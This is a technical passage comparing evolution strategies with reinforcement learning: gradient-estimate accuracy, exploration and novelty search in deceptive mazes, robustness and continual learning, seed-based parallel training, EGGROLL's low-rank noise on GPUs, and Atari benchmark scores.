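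*Exploration in Action Space* (2020), by the same researchers, Vemula, Sun and Bagnell, gives a different rule, which favors noise in the actions when the number of parameters needed to solve the problem is greater than p × H. This is close to a count of the random numbers each method draws. In the formal comparison in *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* (Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues, 2024), noise in the weights takes d random numbers per episode, while noise in the actions takes p at every step, or p × H in all. If the problem needs a million parameters and p = 1, the break-even length under this rule is a million steps. A Pong match lasts thousands of frames, which puts it between the two thresholds, so this kind of theory can't settle which method suits Pong. The experiments by Vemula and colleagues do agree with the theory's general direction.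 Noise in the actions did better when there were far more weights than action dimensions, and noise in the weights pulled ahead on standard control tasks as episodes grew longer.

Salimans and colleagues respond to the worst-case bound by arguing that a large network may be solving a problem of low intrinsic dimension, meaning that few dimensions are needed to solve it. Their example is a linear model that predicts a number from some inputs. If the model receives every input twice, each original weight w is replaced by two weights, w₁ and w₂, but only their sum affects the prediction. They say that ES behaves exactly as before if σ and the learning rate are both halved. Halving the learning rate is correct, but σ should be divided by √2, because two independent noises add up to only √2 times the size of one. Their argument still holds, since the noise in the difference w₁ − w₂ moves the weights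 without changing any prediction.

The example shows that redundant weights need not slow learning, but it doesn't show how many of a game-playing network's weights are redundant. Salimans and colleagues do report that the larger of the two networks they tried on Atari scored better on average.

*On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Zhang, Clune and Stanley, 2017) compares ES gradient estimates with the exact gradients that backpropagation computes for each batch of images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The network had 3,274,634 weights. With 10,000 noisy copies of the network per update, the correlation between the ES estimate and the exact gradient was only 3.9 per cent. Yet after 2,000 updates ES classified 96.99 per cent of the test digits correctly, against 98.69 per cent for ordinary gradient descent.

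The low correlation is about what theory predicts. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (Kaya and Hashemi, 2026) shows that if the score is roughly linear near the current weights, N mirrored pairs give an estimate whose variance is (d + 1)/N times the squared length of the gradient. With this ratio in place of ν/B, the cosine formula gives a correlation of 3.9 per cent for 5,000 pairs and 20 per cent for 137,000 pairs. Zhang and colleagues needed about 274,000 copies to reach 20 per cent. Both of their results fit the formula if the copies came in mirrored pairs, as in Salimans and colleagues' method. The number of pairs needed therefore does grow linearly with the number of weights if the aim is an accurate gradient.

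Learning seems to need much less accuracy than that. Zhang and colleagues added random noise to the exact gradient until its correlation with the original fell to the ES level, and the learning curve was almost identical to that of ES. In 40,000 updates, the noisy gradient reached 98.39 per cent at a correlation of 4 per cent and 98.99 per cent at 20 per cent, compared with 99.11 per cent for the exact gradient. Raising the correlation from 4 to 20 per cent takes about 27 times as many copies and gains 0.6 percentage points. Learning probably tolerates the noise partly because the errors in successive updates are independent and largely cancel, while the small correct component adds up.

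On MNIST, two copies that see the same images differ in score only because their weights differ, and a σ of 0.002 was enough to detect the effect. In a game, luck also changes the score, so Zhang and colleagues expect that σ would have to be larger.

### How small σ must be in a large network

A larger σ has its own drawback in a large network, because the copies lie at a distance of about σ√d from the current weights. This is why, as described above, ES approaches the ordinary gradient if σ shrinks faster than 1/√d. Sarkar and colleagues prove that the gap between the average ES update and the ordinary gradient is then proportional to (σ√d)^α, where α is at most 1 and describes how smoothly the gradient varies. They assume that the score is smooth in some small region around the current weights, that it grows no faster than a polynomial, and that the sizes of the weight vector and the gradient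 stay bounded as d grows.

A made-up score function shows what happens on either side of the threshold. It depends on one weight x and a million others:

f = x − ½ x × (sum of the squares of the other weights)

Suppose all the weights are 0. Raising x then increases f at a rate of 1. In the noisy copies, though, the squares of the other weights add up to about 1,000,000σ², so ES on average estimates a slope of 1 − 500,000σ². The threshold 1/√d is about 0.001.

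- Below it, at σ = 0.0001, the ES slope is 0.995, almost the ordinary gradient.
- At the threshold itself, with σ = 0.001, the slope is 0.5.
- Above it, at σ = 0.02, the slope is −199, and ES lowers x.

The last result is correct for the blurred objective, since the copies are at a distance of about 20, where raising x usually lowers the score. But it doesn't show how to improve the current policy by a small step. The distortion comes from changes in the curvature. If the score is quadratic, ES recovers the exact slope on average for any σ. Sarkar and colleagues extend the convergence result, under stricter smoothness conditions, to the noise used by EGGROLL, their fast version of ES, which takes less computation to generate and apply.

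When ES approaches the ordinary gradient, it moves on average in the same direction as exact gradient ascent on the return. The blurring then contributes nothing, so any remaining advantage has to come from using less computation or running more of it in parallel. Losing the blurring hurts on flat stretches such as the button game at θ = −1, where the ordinary gradient is 0. The theorem holds for a score with jumps only if the jumps lie outside the region that the copies normally explore.

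The theorem also describes the average over infinitely many copies, whereas a real update is affected by luck, and the variance due to luck grows as 1/σ². In the one-weight game with luck and copies that press at random, ES broke even with policy gradients at T = 4/σ², or 400 decisions for σ = 0.1. The break-even length would be 10,000 decisions at σ = 0.02, which Lehman and colleagues used for their walking robot, and 4 million at σ = 0.001, the threshold for a million weights.

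## How each method explores and what kind of player it finds

A Pong agent that loses every point has to try something different to improve. RL agents usually do this by choosing some of their moves at random. If up and down are equally likely, 100 frames of random moves mostly cancel out, and the paddle typically ends about ten steps from where it started. ES instead changes the agent's weights before the match. If the change makes a copy favour moving up, it does so on every frame, and the paddle goes to the top of the screen and stays there. This is a poor strategy, but the copy will hit some balls that a randomly moving paddle never reaches.

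### Random moves and altered weights

*Parameter Space Noise for Exploration* (Plappert, Houthooft and colleagues, 2017) points out that an agent with random noise in its actions will probably act differently each time it returns to the same state. If the noise is in the weights and stays fixed for the whole episode, the agent repeats its choice. *Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017), which trains large networks with a simple genetic algorithm, argues that this makes it easier to learn whether the choice was good. It adds that a single change of weights can push the action in the same direction in many states. The altered network is itself a policy, so, as *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes, some setting of the weights can always reproduce what the agent tried, which is not guaranteed when the noise is in the actions.

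Plappert and colleagues compared two ways of exploring on a row of positions where the agent starts next to the left end. Reaching the left end gives a reward of 0.001, and reaching the right end gives 1. A DQN that explored with occasional random moves failed completely once the row was moderately long, while a DQN with noise in its weights did far better. But they caution that this is a very simple case, because the best policy is to go right everywhere. Weight noise is good at producing that kind of uniform preference.

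The learner in this test was a DQN, so an RL method can explore by altering weights, as ES does, and still learn from individual rewards. Plappert and colleagues also added weight noise to TRPO and to DDPG, a relative of Q-learning for continuous controls. With noise in the controls of HalfCheetah, the running robot, DDPG soon got stuck flipping the robot onto its back and wriggling forwards. With noise in the weights, DDPG began the same way but went on to find better gaits. In 21 Atari games, a DQN with weight noise often beat one with random actions, notably in Enduro and Freeway, and did about as well in the rest. Neither kind of noise was enough for Montezuma's Revenge.

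### When every copy presses the same button

Weight noise helps only if it changes the agent's behavior in a useful way. Salimans and colleagues found that in some Atari games, random changes to a standard network tended to produce policies that took the same action whatever was on the screen. If all the copies play like this, few earn any reward, and ES gets little information about how to improve the policy.

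For example, suppose a unit in the network outputs 5.01 on one Pong screen and 4.99 on another, and noise adds 0.02 to the weight connecting this unit to the move "up". The score for "up" then rises by about 0.1 on both screens, and the two increases differ by only 0.0004. The noise makes the agent favor "up" more on both screens but hardly changes how it responds to the difference between them.

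Batch normalisation, a standard technique for training networks, subtracts a unit's average output over a batch of inputs and divides by the standard deviation. If the average is 5 and the standard deviation is 0.01, the two outputs become +1 and −1. The same noise now raises the score for "up" by 0.02 on one screen and lowers it by 0.02 on the other, so the copy's moves depend on the screen. Salimans and colleagues used virtual batch normalisation, in which the batch is a fixed set of screens chosen at the start of training. With this change, ES matched policy gradient methods on most games.

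Each altered copy has to process the fixed batch again, because its units have different averages. Salimans and colleagues considered this extra computation negligible next to the thousands of steps in an episode. Such and colleagues, however, give it as one of two reasons their GA ran faster than ES. Their GA's mutations produced varied enough policies without normalisation. Plappert and colleagues preferred layer normalisation, which averages over the units in a layer instead of over a batch, because virtual batch normalisation worked less consistently for them.

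Robots with continuous controls can have a related problem, since a small change in the weights may change the forces on the joints only slightly. For hopping and swimming robots, Salimans and colleagues restricted each control to ten levels, so that a small change in the weights could cause a jump in behaviour. ES can use a network that isn't differentiable, as long as adding noise to the weights changes how the network behaves.

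### How strong is the evidence from unusual gaits?

Salimans and colleagues also claim that ES explores better than policy gradient methods such as TRPO. Their evidence is that a simulated humanoid robot trained with ES learned a wide variety of gaits, including walking sideways and backwards, and that they never observed these gaits with TRPO.

This claim appears in the paper's introduction with no count of how many runs of each method produced which gait and no measure of variety, so it is closer to an anecdote than a measurement. The number of runs matters because a gait that TRPO produces in one run out of ten would be absent from a set of seven runs almost half the time.

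Even if the difference is real, it may not show better exploration. Each ES run ends with a single policy, so a variety of gaits means different runs settled on different solutions. A method that explored thoroughly within each run might find the best gait every time and show no variety. A better test is whether a method can leave a solution that looks good at first for a better one.

### Rewards that lead into a trap

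A reward is deceptive if following it leads the agent away from the best solution. Such and colleagues built a maze with this property, the Image Hard Maze. A small wheeled robot sees an image of the maze from above and has 400 steps to reach a goal. Its reward depends on its straight-line distance from the goal, ignoring the walls, so a robot that always tries to get closer ends up in a dead end.

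Novelty search, which Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley had developed for problems of this kind, ignores the reward and favours behaviour that nobody in the population has shown before. In the maze, it worked as follows:

1. Describe each robot's behaviour by the position where it finishes.
2. Score the robot by its average distance from the 25 nearest finishing positions, counting both the current population and an archive of earlier robots.
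3. Breed from the robots with the highest scores, and add each robot to the archive with a probability of 1 per cent.

A dead end scores well when the first robots reach it. As the archive fills with robots that finished there, its score falls and selection starts to favour robots that finish elsewhere.

With a network of more than four million weights, the GA with novelty search found the goal, and every method that trained on the reward failed. The ordinary GA and DQN ended up in the larger of two traps. A2C, a version of A3C whose parallel copies update in step, got stuck in another part of the maze. ES did significantly worse than the ordinary GA. In two of ten runs it got through a narrow corridor and ended in the same trap as the GA. In the other eight it stopped near an earlier trap, apparently because it could not reliably learn to pass through the corridor. Such and colleagues blame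 the averaging in ES. As on the narrowing ridge described earlier, ES does not follow its best copies if most of the others do badly, in this case by crashing into the walls.

DQN and A2C explored the maze only through their default random actions, so the results don't show that RL explores worse than evolution. Such and colleagues say that DQN and A2C might have matched novelty search if they had used added exploration techniques.

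*Improving Exploration in Evolution Strategies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Conti, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) combines novelty search with ES in three versions. NS-ES keeps the ES update but replaces each copy's return with its novelty. NSR-ES uses the average of a copy's rank in novelty and its rank in return. NSRA-ES starts with the return alone. It moves 5 per cent of the weighting to novelty whenever 50 updates pass without a new best score, and moves 5 per cent back after each new best. All three versions train several agents that share an archive, and they update the more novel agents more often.

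Conti and colleagues tested these methods on the humanoid robot, first on open ground and then with a three-sided enclosure just in front of the starting point. With the enclosure, the reward was the distance travelled forwards. The table gives the median score over ten runs. The two columns use different rewards, so scores can only be compared within a column.

| Method | Open ground | With the enclosure |
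|---|---|---|
| ES | 8,098.5 | 5.3 |
| NS-ES | 6,010.5 | 16.5 |
| NSR-ES | 6,756.9 | 31.2 |
| NSRA-ES | 7,923.1 | 37.1 |

The robot trained with ES walked into the enclosure and stayed there in every run. ES did best on open ground, although its lead over NSRA-ES was not significant. The robot trained with NS-ES learned to walk without using the reward, presumably because a robot that falls over at once always finishes in much the same place.

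In the Atari game Seaquest, the player commands a submarine that has to surface for air, which means giving up points for a while. ES got stuck on a strategy of diving to the bottom, shooting fish and never surfacing, which scored 960. NSR-ES learned to surface and scored 2,329.7. NSRA-ES stayed at 960 until Conti and colleagues had it adjust its weighting every 10 updates instead of every 50. They tested 12 games, including five chosen because ES had got stuck in them. NSR-ES beat ES in all five, though only narrowly in Beam Rider and Freeway. It did worse in six of the other seven, and every version scored zero in the seventh, Montezuma's Revenge.

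One reviewer for the machine learning conference NIPS (2018) called the enclosure "overcrafted" for the algorithm. Another asked whether a larger σ, or restarting ES, would work as well. Restarting would probably not have helped with the enclosure, since the agent walked into it in all ten ES runs. A larger σ might have helped, but Conti and colleagues kept σ at 0.02 throughout. The doubt about tuning is stronger for Seaquest, because they acknowledge that Salimans and colleagues did not run into this trap with different settings.

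Researchers also have to decide what counts as different behaviour. The finishing position is a natural choice for a maze or a walking robot. For Atari, Conti and colleagues compared the contents of the console's memory at every step, which include information such as the positions of enemies. This gave the training method information that an ordinary learner would not have, although the policy saw only the screen. Conti and colleagues expect that novelty search would also be fairly easy to combine with policy gradients.

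### Weights whose neighbours also play well

Because ES raises the average return of its noisy copies, it favours networks that still play well after random changes, even if a more delicate network would score higher. This was a handicap in the maze corridor. Lehman and colleagues examined whether it also makes the trained networks unusually robust to such changes.

Lehman and colleagues trained ten networks with each of ES, a GA and TRPO to control the humanoid robot, using the same architecture for all of them. They took the networks from the stage of training at which each method scored about 6,000, a common standard for a competent gait. They then made 1,000 randomly altered versions of each network and averaged each version's return over 100 episodes. The robustness score is the median return of the altered versions divided by the return of the original, so a score of 0.5 means that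 the typical altered version earns half the original's return.

With σ = 0.02, the ES networks were significantly more robust than those from either of the other methods. ES had an advantage because it had trained with noise of exactly this size. The GA had trained with noise about a ninth as large, since bigger mutations disrupted its progress. But when Lehman and colleagues tested the GA's networks with this smaller noise, the networks still held up less well than the ES networks did with the larger noise.

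The TRPO networks were also more robust than the GA's, although TRPO never alters weights at random. Training with mutations is therefore not enough to make networks robust. A GA keeps an individual for its own score, even if networks with similar weights would play badly, whereas ES moves towards weights whose randomly altered copies score well on average.

This is evidence against the suggestion by Raisbeck and colleagues that ES succeeded in 2017 just by following the ordinary gradient. If it had, there would be no obvious reason for its networks to withstand noise better than TRPO's. The evidence is not conclusive, because TRPO differs from ES in other ways too. For example, if the two methods typically produced weights of different sizes, noise with the same σ would change one method's networks proportionally more than the other's.

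Robustness to random weight changes is of little use in itself, because nobody plans to change a finished network's weights at random. Lehman and colleagues speculate that it might also help a network cope with noise in the game or with new opponents in self-play, but they tested neither idea.

### Learning new tasks without losing old ones

A network that still performs well when its weights change might learn a new task without forgetting the old one. Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* by training agents on tasks that kept changing. PPO tends to lose plasticity on such tasks, meaning it learns each new one less well than a fresh network would.

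The study compared ES and a GA with PPO and four extensions of PPO. TRAC-PPO pulls the weights back towards their starting values, ReDo-PPO resets neurons that have become inactive, and C-CHAIN discourages updates that change the policy's behaviour in unrelated states. The fourth extension was population-based training (PBT), in which up to eight PPO learners took turns training and copies of the strongest periodically replaced the weakest.

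Three of the tasks were classic control problems: balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), swinging up a two-part pendulum (Acrobot) and driving an underpowered car up a hill (MountainCar). The other tasks were finding a goal in a room (MiniGrid), HalfCheetah, and Kinetix, a set of physics puzzles that the agent sees as pixels and plays with a network of more than a million weights. Nisioti and colleagues changed the tasks by shifting all the observations, altering the physics or the level, or reversing the actions, so that the output for "left" meant "right". Each run had twenty tasks in a row, which either alternated between two tasks or followed a longer sequence. All the methods had the same number of game steps per task, and none received a signal when the task changed.

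The main score was learning minus forgetting. Learning is the average return at the end of training on each task. Forgetting is how much of that return the agent later loses, measured at the next switch if two tasks alternate and at the end of the run otherwise. On a scale where 0 is an untrained network and 1 is the best method's learning, an agent that reaches 0.9 and then loses 0.5 scores 0.4. For population-based methods, Nisioti and colleagues scored a single network whose weights were the average of the population's weights.

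They counted a method as the winner of a setting if it had the highest score and was significantly better than every method in the other family. ES won 8 of the 18 settings by this standard, and no RL method won any. ES did not have to be significantly better than the GA, which is in the same family.

The GA learned best in ten of the 18 settings but forgot more than ES in all of them. TRAC-PPO, ReDo-PPO and C-CHAIN each forgot more than plain PPO in more than half of the settings, though C-CHAIN learned better than PPO in 15. PBT had the best score among the RL methods in eight settings, but apparently not because of its population. Its eight learners shared one budget, so each made only an eighth of the usual updates, and a single PPO learner limited to that many updates did about as well as PBT on Acrobot and MountainCar with shifted observations.

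Nisioti and colleagues explain the results in terms of a solution's neighbourhood, the surrounding region of weights that still solves the task. If the neighbourhoods of two tasks overlap, a network in the overlap can play both. To measure a neighbourhood's width, they made random changes to the weights, increasing their size until half of the altered networks failed. They scaled the changes to the size of the weights, which removes one objection to the humanoid test. In the classic control and MiniGrid settings, the median width for ES was 3.9 times that for PPO, while the median for the GA was 2.3 times that for PPO.

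They then measured what share of randomly altered networks could solve both the current task and the next one. This share had a rank correlation of 0.77 with learning minus forgetting (1 would mean identical rankings). But the two quantities are not independent, because a network whose neighbours can play both tasks can probably play both itself, and so has forgotten little. The correlation fits the explanation but cannot show that wide neighbourhoods cause the better balance between learning and forgetting. The Kinetix results also fit the explanation poorly, because ES learned the levels better than the RL methods did, although ES's neighbourhoods there were no wider than PPO's when measured by return.

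An artificial landscape with two weights shows why a GA might forget more than ES. In it, the solutions to two alternating tasks overlapped on a plateau. ES settled on the plateau and stayed, while the GA ended there in only 1 of 24 runs. All the networks on the plateau score the same, so selection does not keep the GA's population there. The population drifts until a switch between tasks pulls it towards one task's peak. ES also left the plateau when its noise was wider than the plateau.

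The GA's spread-out population is an advantage when a new task requires very different weights, because some member may already be close to a solution. Adding novelty search increased this advantage in DeepSea, an exploration game where only one sequence of twelve moves earns a reward and each new task changed the correct moves. The GA with novelty search found the new sequence after 57 per cent of the task changes, compared with 11 per cent for the plain GA. However, members may solve a task in different ways, so a network with their average weights may not solve it.

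When Nisioti and colleagues reversed the actions in Acrobot and MountainCar, ES learned one ordering and never the other. After each switch, almost all its copies did equally badly, so their scores gave no direction for an update. PPO, C-CHAIN and PBT had the same problem on MountainCar. Only the GA fully learned both orderings in both games, and it forgot each one as it learned the other. ES was also sensitive to its noise scale, σ, in the classic control and MiniGrid tests. It learned with the chosen σ and with three times that value, but it failed in every setting with ten times that value and in most settings with values below the chosen one.

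On HalfCheetah, the RL methods reached higher returns than ES and the GA whether or not the task changed. Nisioti and colleagues suggest that good running gaits need finely tuned weights, and that gradient steps can climb narrow peaks that ES smooths over. When the tasks stayed the same, PPO and most of its extensions also collected the most reward on the classic control problems and MiniGrid. The advantage of ES in these games was therefore mainly that it coped better with change. Studies disagree on whether ES also forgets less when it is used to train language models.

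## Spreading training over many processors

ES needs many noisy copies for each update, but the copies do not depend on one another, so they can all play at the same time. Communication is usually the hard part of using many processors, because every processor needs the current weights and the results from all of them must be combined into a single update.

### One number per episode

In the usual parallel version of a policy gradient method, each worker (a processor that plays the game) calculates a gradient from its own episodes and sends it to the others. A gradient has one number per weight, so for a network with 1.7 million weights and 4 bytes per number, it takes up 6.8 MB. If an ES worker sent its noise values along with its score, the message would be just as large.

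Salimans and colleagues found a way to avoid sending the noise. A computer produces random numbers by a fixed calculation that starts from an integer, the seed, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. Their method works as follows:

1. Before training, every worker receives the same starting weights and the seeds of all the workers.
2. Each worker draws noise from its own seed, adds it to the weights and plays an episode.
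3. It sends the return, a single number, to every other worker.
4. It uses the other workers' seeds to regenerate their noise, and then calculates the update from all the noise and all the returns.

All the workers do the same calculation with the same numbers, so they arrive at the same new weights without sending them to each other. A return takes 4 bytes, and the gradient is 1.7 million times larger. With 1,440 workers, each receives less than 6 kB per update.

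Each worker has to do extra calculation to rebuild all the workers' noise. With 1,440 workers and 1.7 million weights, the sum in step 4 takes about 2.4 billion multiplications, about as many as a fully connected network of that size needs to choose 1,440 moves. To save time, Salimans and colleagues filled a large block of memory with noise at the start of training and had each worker pick stretches of it at random. The stretches can overlap, so the noise is not strictly independent, but this caused no problems in practice. Step 4 took only a small fraction of the total time even with 1,440 workers. For much larger networks, the researchers suggest that each worker could change only some of the weights.

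In some versions of ES, each worker instead sends a seed and a score to a central learner, which sends back the new weights. Allen and colleagues point out that these weights make up the vast majority of the traffic.

Workers also lose time waiting for each other, because some episodes last much longer than others. Salimans and colleagues therefore capped the length of an episode. With a cap of twice the average length, for example, workers are busy at least half the time. Allen and colleagues object that the cap discards information only from long episodes. For a walking robot, whose episode ends when it falls, this understates the scores of the copies that stay up longest.

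Allen and colleagues let the workers play without a cap and use results that arrive late. Suppose a worker tests the weights θ_old + σε, and the learner has moved on to θ_new by the time the score arrives. The learner treats the tested weights as a noisy copy of θ_new, with the noise σε + θ_old − θ_new. No worker has to wait, but the noise in late results averages to θ_old − θ_new instead of zero. If the recent updates raised the score, this can act like momentum and push the weights further in the same direction. Allen and colleagues conclude that one cannot tell from theory alone whether the net effect is good.

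### The humanoid scaling test

To test how well ES uses extra processors, Salimans and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid robot to walk and measured how long it took to reach a score of 6,000. They ran each set-up seven times and took the median time. One machine with 18 cores needed about 11 hours, and 80 machines with 1,440 cores needed 10 minutes. Perfect scaling would have cut the time by a factor of 80, to about 8 minutes. Total computation rose only from about 200 to 240 core-hours.

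According to Salimans and colleagues, the best RL methods of the time needed about a day for this task, which they considered comparable to 11 hours of ES on one machine. The gap between a day and 10 minutes therefore comes mostly from using 80 times as much hardware. The test shows that ES can use that hardware effectively, but not whether RL could, because the paper reports no RL run on 1,440 cores. Salimans and colleagues argue that RL would gain less, partly because gradients are large and partly because learning a value function is inherently sequential. Whenever the policy changes a lot, the value function needs several updates to catch up.

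ES also has a sequential part, since each update takes at least as long as its longest episode. Once every copy has its own processor, adding more can only make the population larger, which saves time only if the better estimates let ES reach the goal in fewer updates.

### Reinforcement learning becomes parallel too

In 2018, researchers at DeepMind published IMPALA, an RL system in which many workers play the game and send their experience to a central learner. The learner corrects for the workers' slightly outdated policies. IMPALA's workers still have to send far more data than ES workers do.

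A bigger change came when simulators moved to GPUs, chips that do thousands of simple calculations at once. Simulators such as Isaac Gym and Brax run thousands of copies of a game on one chip. *EvoRL* (Zheng, Cheng and Tan, 2025), which presents a software framework for both families of methods, puts the training speedup from Isaac Gym at 100 to 1,000 times. If the games, the network and the learning algorithm all run on the same chip, workers no longer need to send gradients between machines, so shared seeds save very little communication.

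RL methods now make heavy use of parallel simulation. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) combines parallel simulation with RL methods tuned for it, although its task differs from the 2017 humanoid test. Even TRPO, which Salimans and colleagues compared with ES, has become faster. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) tested a version of TRPO with a limit on unsafe behaviour and reports that running about 8,000 simulations at once cut training time substantially with no loss of reward. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) reports that PPO with 2,048 parallel simulations often reached high scores sooner than two RL methods that need less data. ES likewise used more data to save time in 2017.

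ES also runs faster on GPUs. Zheng, Cheng and Tan found that ES updates for a swimming robot ran up to 60 times faster on a single GPU than in a version that used the same machine's CPU cores.

These timings compare RL with RL or ES with ES, so they do not show which family is faster at a given game today. But they remove the main reason to expect ES to train faster, which was that only ES could use so many processors. ES still has two advantages. It needs no backpropagation, which Salimans and colleagues estimate saves about two thirds of the computation per episode, and its workers send so little data that they can run on machines with slow connections.

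### Why plain ES wastes a GPU

A GPU can multiply numbers much faster than it can fetch them from memory. An Nvidia H100 can do about 300 arithmetic operations in the time it takes to read one byte, according to Sarkar and colleagues. A program therefore has to use each number many times after reading it to keep the chip busy.

Using a GPU efficiently is easy in RL because all the parallel games use the same policy. The GPU reads each weight once and applies it to the observations from every game. In plain ES, every copy of the policy has its own weights, so the GPU does only one multiplication and one addition for each weight it reads. A weight takes up 2 bytes in the usual 16-bit format. Sarkar and colleagues show that plain ES always does less than one operation per byte, however large the population is. At that rate, the GPU uses less than a three-hundredth of its arithmetic capacity.

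A population can also be too large to fit in a GPU's memory. A layer with 8,192 inputs and 8,192 outputs has 67 million weights, which take up 134 MB at two bytes each. Storing a separate copy for each of 1,024 population members requires 137 GB for this layer alone, more than the 80 GB on a typical H100.

One remedy is to let each copy play many games at once, so that the GPU can reuse the copy's weights. For a layer of this size, each copy would have to play more than 300 games. That makes the copy's score more accurate, but the same computation could have tested 300 changes to the weights.

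### How EGGROLL shares the work

EGGROLL, the method that Sarkar and colleagues introduced, lets every individual have its own noise while the GPU does most of the work with one shared set of weights. Take a layer with m outputs and n inputs, whose weights form a matrix M with m rows and n columns. Plain ES draws a separate random number for each of the mn entries. EGGROLL draws two thin matrices, A with m rows and r columns and B with n rows and r columns, and uses the noise

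E = ABᵀ/√r

where r, the rank, is a small number, often 1. At rank 1, A and B are just two lists of numbers, and each entry of E is a number from A times a number from B. For example, if A = (1, −2) and B = (0.5, 1), the rows of E are (0.5, 1) and (−1, −2). Dividing by √r keeps the variance of each entry at 1, whatever the rank. For a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, 512 random numbers replace 65,536.

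The saving in time comes from never building E. If x is the input to the layer, the output of an individual with weights M + σE is

(M + σE)x = Mx + (σ/√r) A(Bᵀx)

The GPU calculates Mx for the whole population in one large matrix multiplication, even though each individual may be playing a different game and have a different x. The second term differs for each individual but takes little computation. At rank 1, Bᵀx is a single number, and the GPU multiplies the list A by it. In the 256×256 layer, Mx takes 65,536 multiplications per individual, and the second term adds about 512, or less than 1 per cent.

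At rank 1, every row of E is a multiple of the same list, so each individual tries only a very restricted kind of change. The update does not have this restriction because it sums all the individuals' noise matrices, weighted by their scores. For example, adding the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0) to the one with rows (0, 0) and (0, 1) gives a matrix whose rows are not multiples of each other. With N independent noise matrices of rank r, the update has rank Nr, up to the layer's maximum. For the 256×256 layer at rank 1, 256 independent noise matrices are enough for full rank. The GPU can calculate this sum as a single matrix multiplication, again without building any E.

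Sarkar and colleagues kept the shared seeds and made the messages even smaller by using mirrored pairs and recording only which copy in each pair did better, or that they tied. Five such results have 3⁵ = 243 possible combinations, so they fit in one byte. The results from a population of a million take up about 105 kB.

### How much faster is EGGROLL?

In Sarkar and colleagues' speed test, EGGROLL reached up to 91 per cent of the speed of pure inference, which runs one unaltered network on the same inputs without training it. They reported that EGGROLL was more than a hundred times faster than plain ES for large networks and large populations. The test used favourable conditions, with a single layer of 8,192 inputs and outputs, up to 1,024 inputs at once, and noise prepared in advance. Generating the noise during the test made EGGROLL slower.

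The gain is much smaller for the networks usually used to play games. In three cooperative games, using networks with layers only 64 units wide, EGGROLL trained at most 2.4 times as fast as plain ES. In some single-player games it took longer to train than plain ES, which Sarkar and colleagues attribute to differences in episode length. Its scores in those games mostly matched or beat those of plain ES.

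Sarkar and colleagues used a population of 1,048,576, their largest, to train a small language model from scratch to predict text one character at a time. This population fitted on a single GPU, and the 2017 experiments used at most 1,440. The model did slightly better than a standard network trained by backpropagation on the same amount of data per update, but the run took about 180 times as many GPU-hours.

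That figure does not apply to games, where RL has to estimate its gradient from samples instead of calculating it exactly. But it does show that running a million individuals still takes a lot of computation, even with EGGROLL. Although the individuals all shared the same 16 sequences of text at each update, the GPU had to calculate separate predictions for each individual.

### What the low-rank noise costs

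In a September 2026 analysis, Kaya and Hashemi found that because EGGROLL uses low-rank noise, its average update is generally not the exact gradient of the blurred score, and may not be the gradient of any function. The ES formula, which multiplies each score by the noise, gives the gradient of the blurred score only if the noise has a suitable distribution, such as the bell curve. EGGROLL uses this formula even though its noise is made from products of random numbers, which do not follow a bell curve.

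Kaya and Hashemi constructed an extreme case with a 2×2 weight matrix and σ = 1. The average update pushes the weights away from a strict local maximum of both the score and its blurred version at rank 1, but pulls them towards it at rank 2. The example depends on a score that rises and falls repeatedly within the range of the noise. If the score is quadratic, EGGROLL's average update is exactly right for any rank and any σ. For other smooth scores, the leading error from the low rank is proportional to σ²/r, so it shrinks quickly as σ decreases.

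Low-rank noise adds little random error. Kaya and Hashemi found that, if the score is roughly linear near the current weights, rank-1 noise raises the variance of the estimate by only 0.098 per cent for a layer 4,096 units wide. Their formula gives 1.6 per cent for a 256×256 layer and about 6 per cent for one 64 units wide. For the 256×256 layer, a slightly larger population therefore makes up for drawing 512 random numbers instead of 65,536.

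Kaya and Hashemi also proposed an improvement, LOO-ROLL. EGGROLL's mirrored pairs use two evaluations for every noise matrix, while LOO-ROLL evaluates each matrix once and subtracts the average score of all the other individuals. If an individual scores −18 and the others average −20, its noise gets a weight of +2. As with Williams's baseline, the subtraction leaves the average update unchanged, because the other scores do not depend on this individual's noise. LOO-ROLL can therefore test twice as many noise matrices with the same number of evaluations, which roughly halved the squared error of the estimate in measurements on parts of a language model.

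In full training runs on language models, the smaller error made almost no difference when both methods used the same number of evaluations. In comparisons at equal time, LOO-ROLL used the evaluations it saved to make more updates, and it did better in 11 of 14.

It is uncertain whether this would help as much in games. If both copies in a mirrored pair start from the same position, subtracting their scores cancels the luck of that position, whereas an average over individuals that started from other positions does not cancel it.

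## Tests on Atari games and simulated robots

Salimans and colleagues tested evolution strategies on Atari games and simulated robots to see whether the fast training produced good players. These were the usual tests in 2017, and RL researchers had already published scores for them.

### Fifty-one Atari games

Salimans and colleagues trained ES on 51 games, for a billion frames each. Training on one game took about an hour on 720 CPU cores. They prepared the screen images as A3C's developers had done, started from the same network design, and used one set of hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate and σ) for all the games. They compared the final scores with published scores for A3C after a day of training and 320 million frames. ES scored higher in 23 games and lower in 28.

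ES trained in an hour and A3C in a day, but ES used about twice as many core-hours. A3C ran on 16 cores, for a total of 384 core-hours. The two methods did roughly the same amount of neural network calculation, because ES used about three times as many frames but needed only about a third as much calculation per frame.

The count of 23 to 28 suggests two methods of similar strength, but in many games they were nowhere near each other.

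| Game | A3C, one day | ES, one hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 11.4 | 21.0 |
| Freeway | 0.1 | 31.0 |
| Kangaroo | 106 | 11,200 |
| Venture | 19 | 760 |
| Breakout | 551.6 | 9.5 |
| Qbert | 13,752.3 | 147.5 |
| Demon Attack | 84,997.5 | 1,166.5 |
| Star Gunner | 64,393 | 1,470 |

ES scored more than ten times as much as A3C in Freeway, Kangaroo and Venture. A3C scored more than ten times as much as ES in the last four games in the table, and also in Beam Rider and Gopher. (In Montezuma's Revenge, A3C scored 53 and ES nothing, and both count as failures.)

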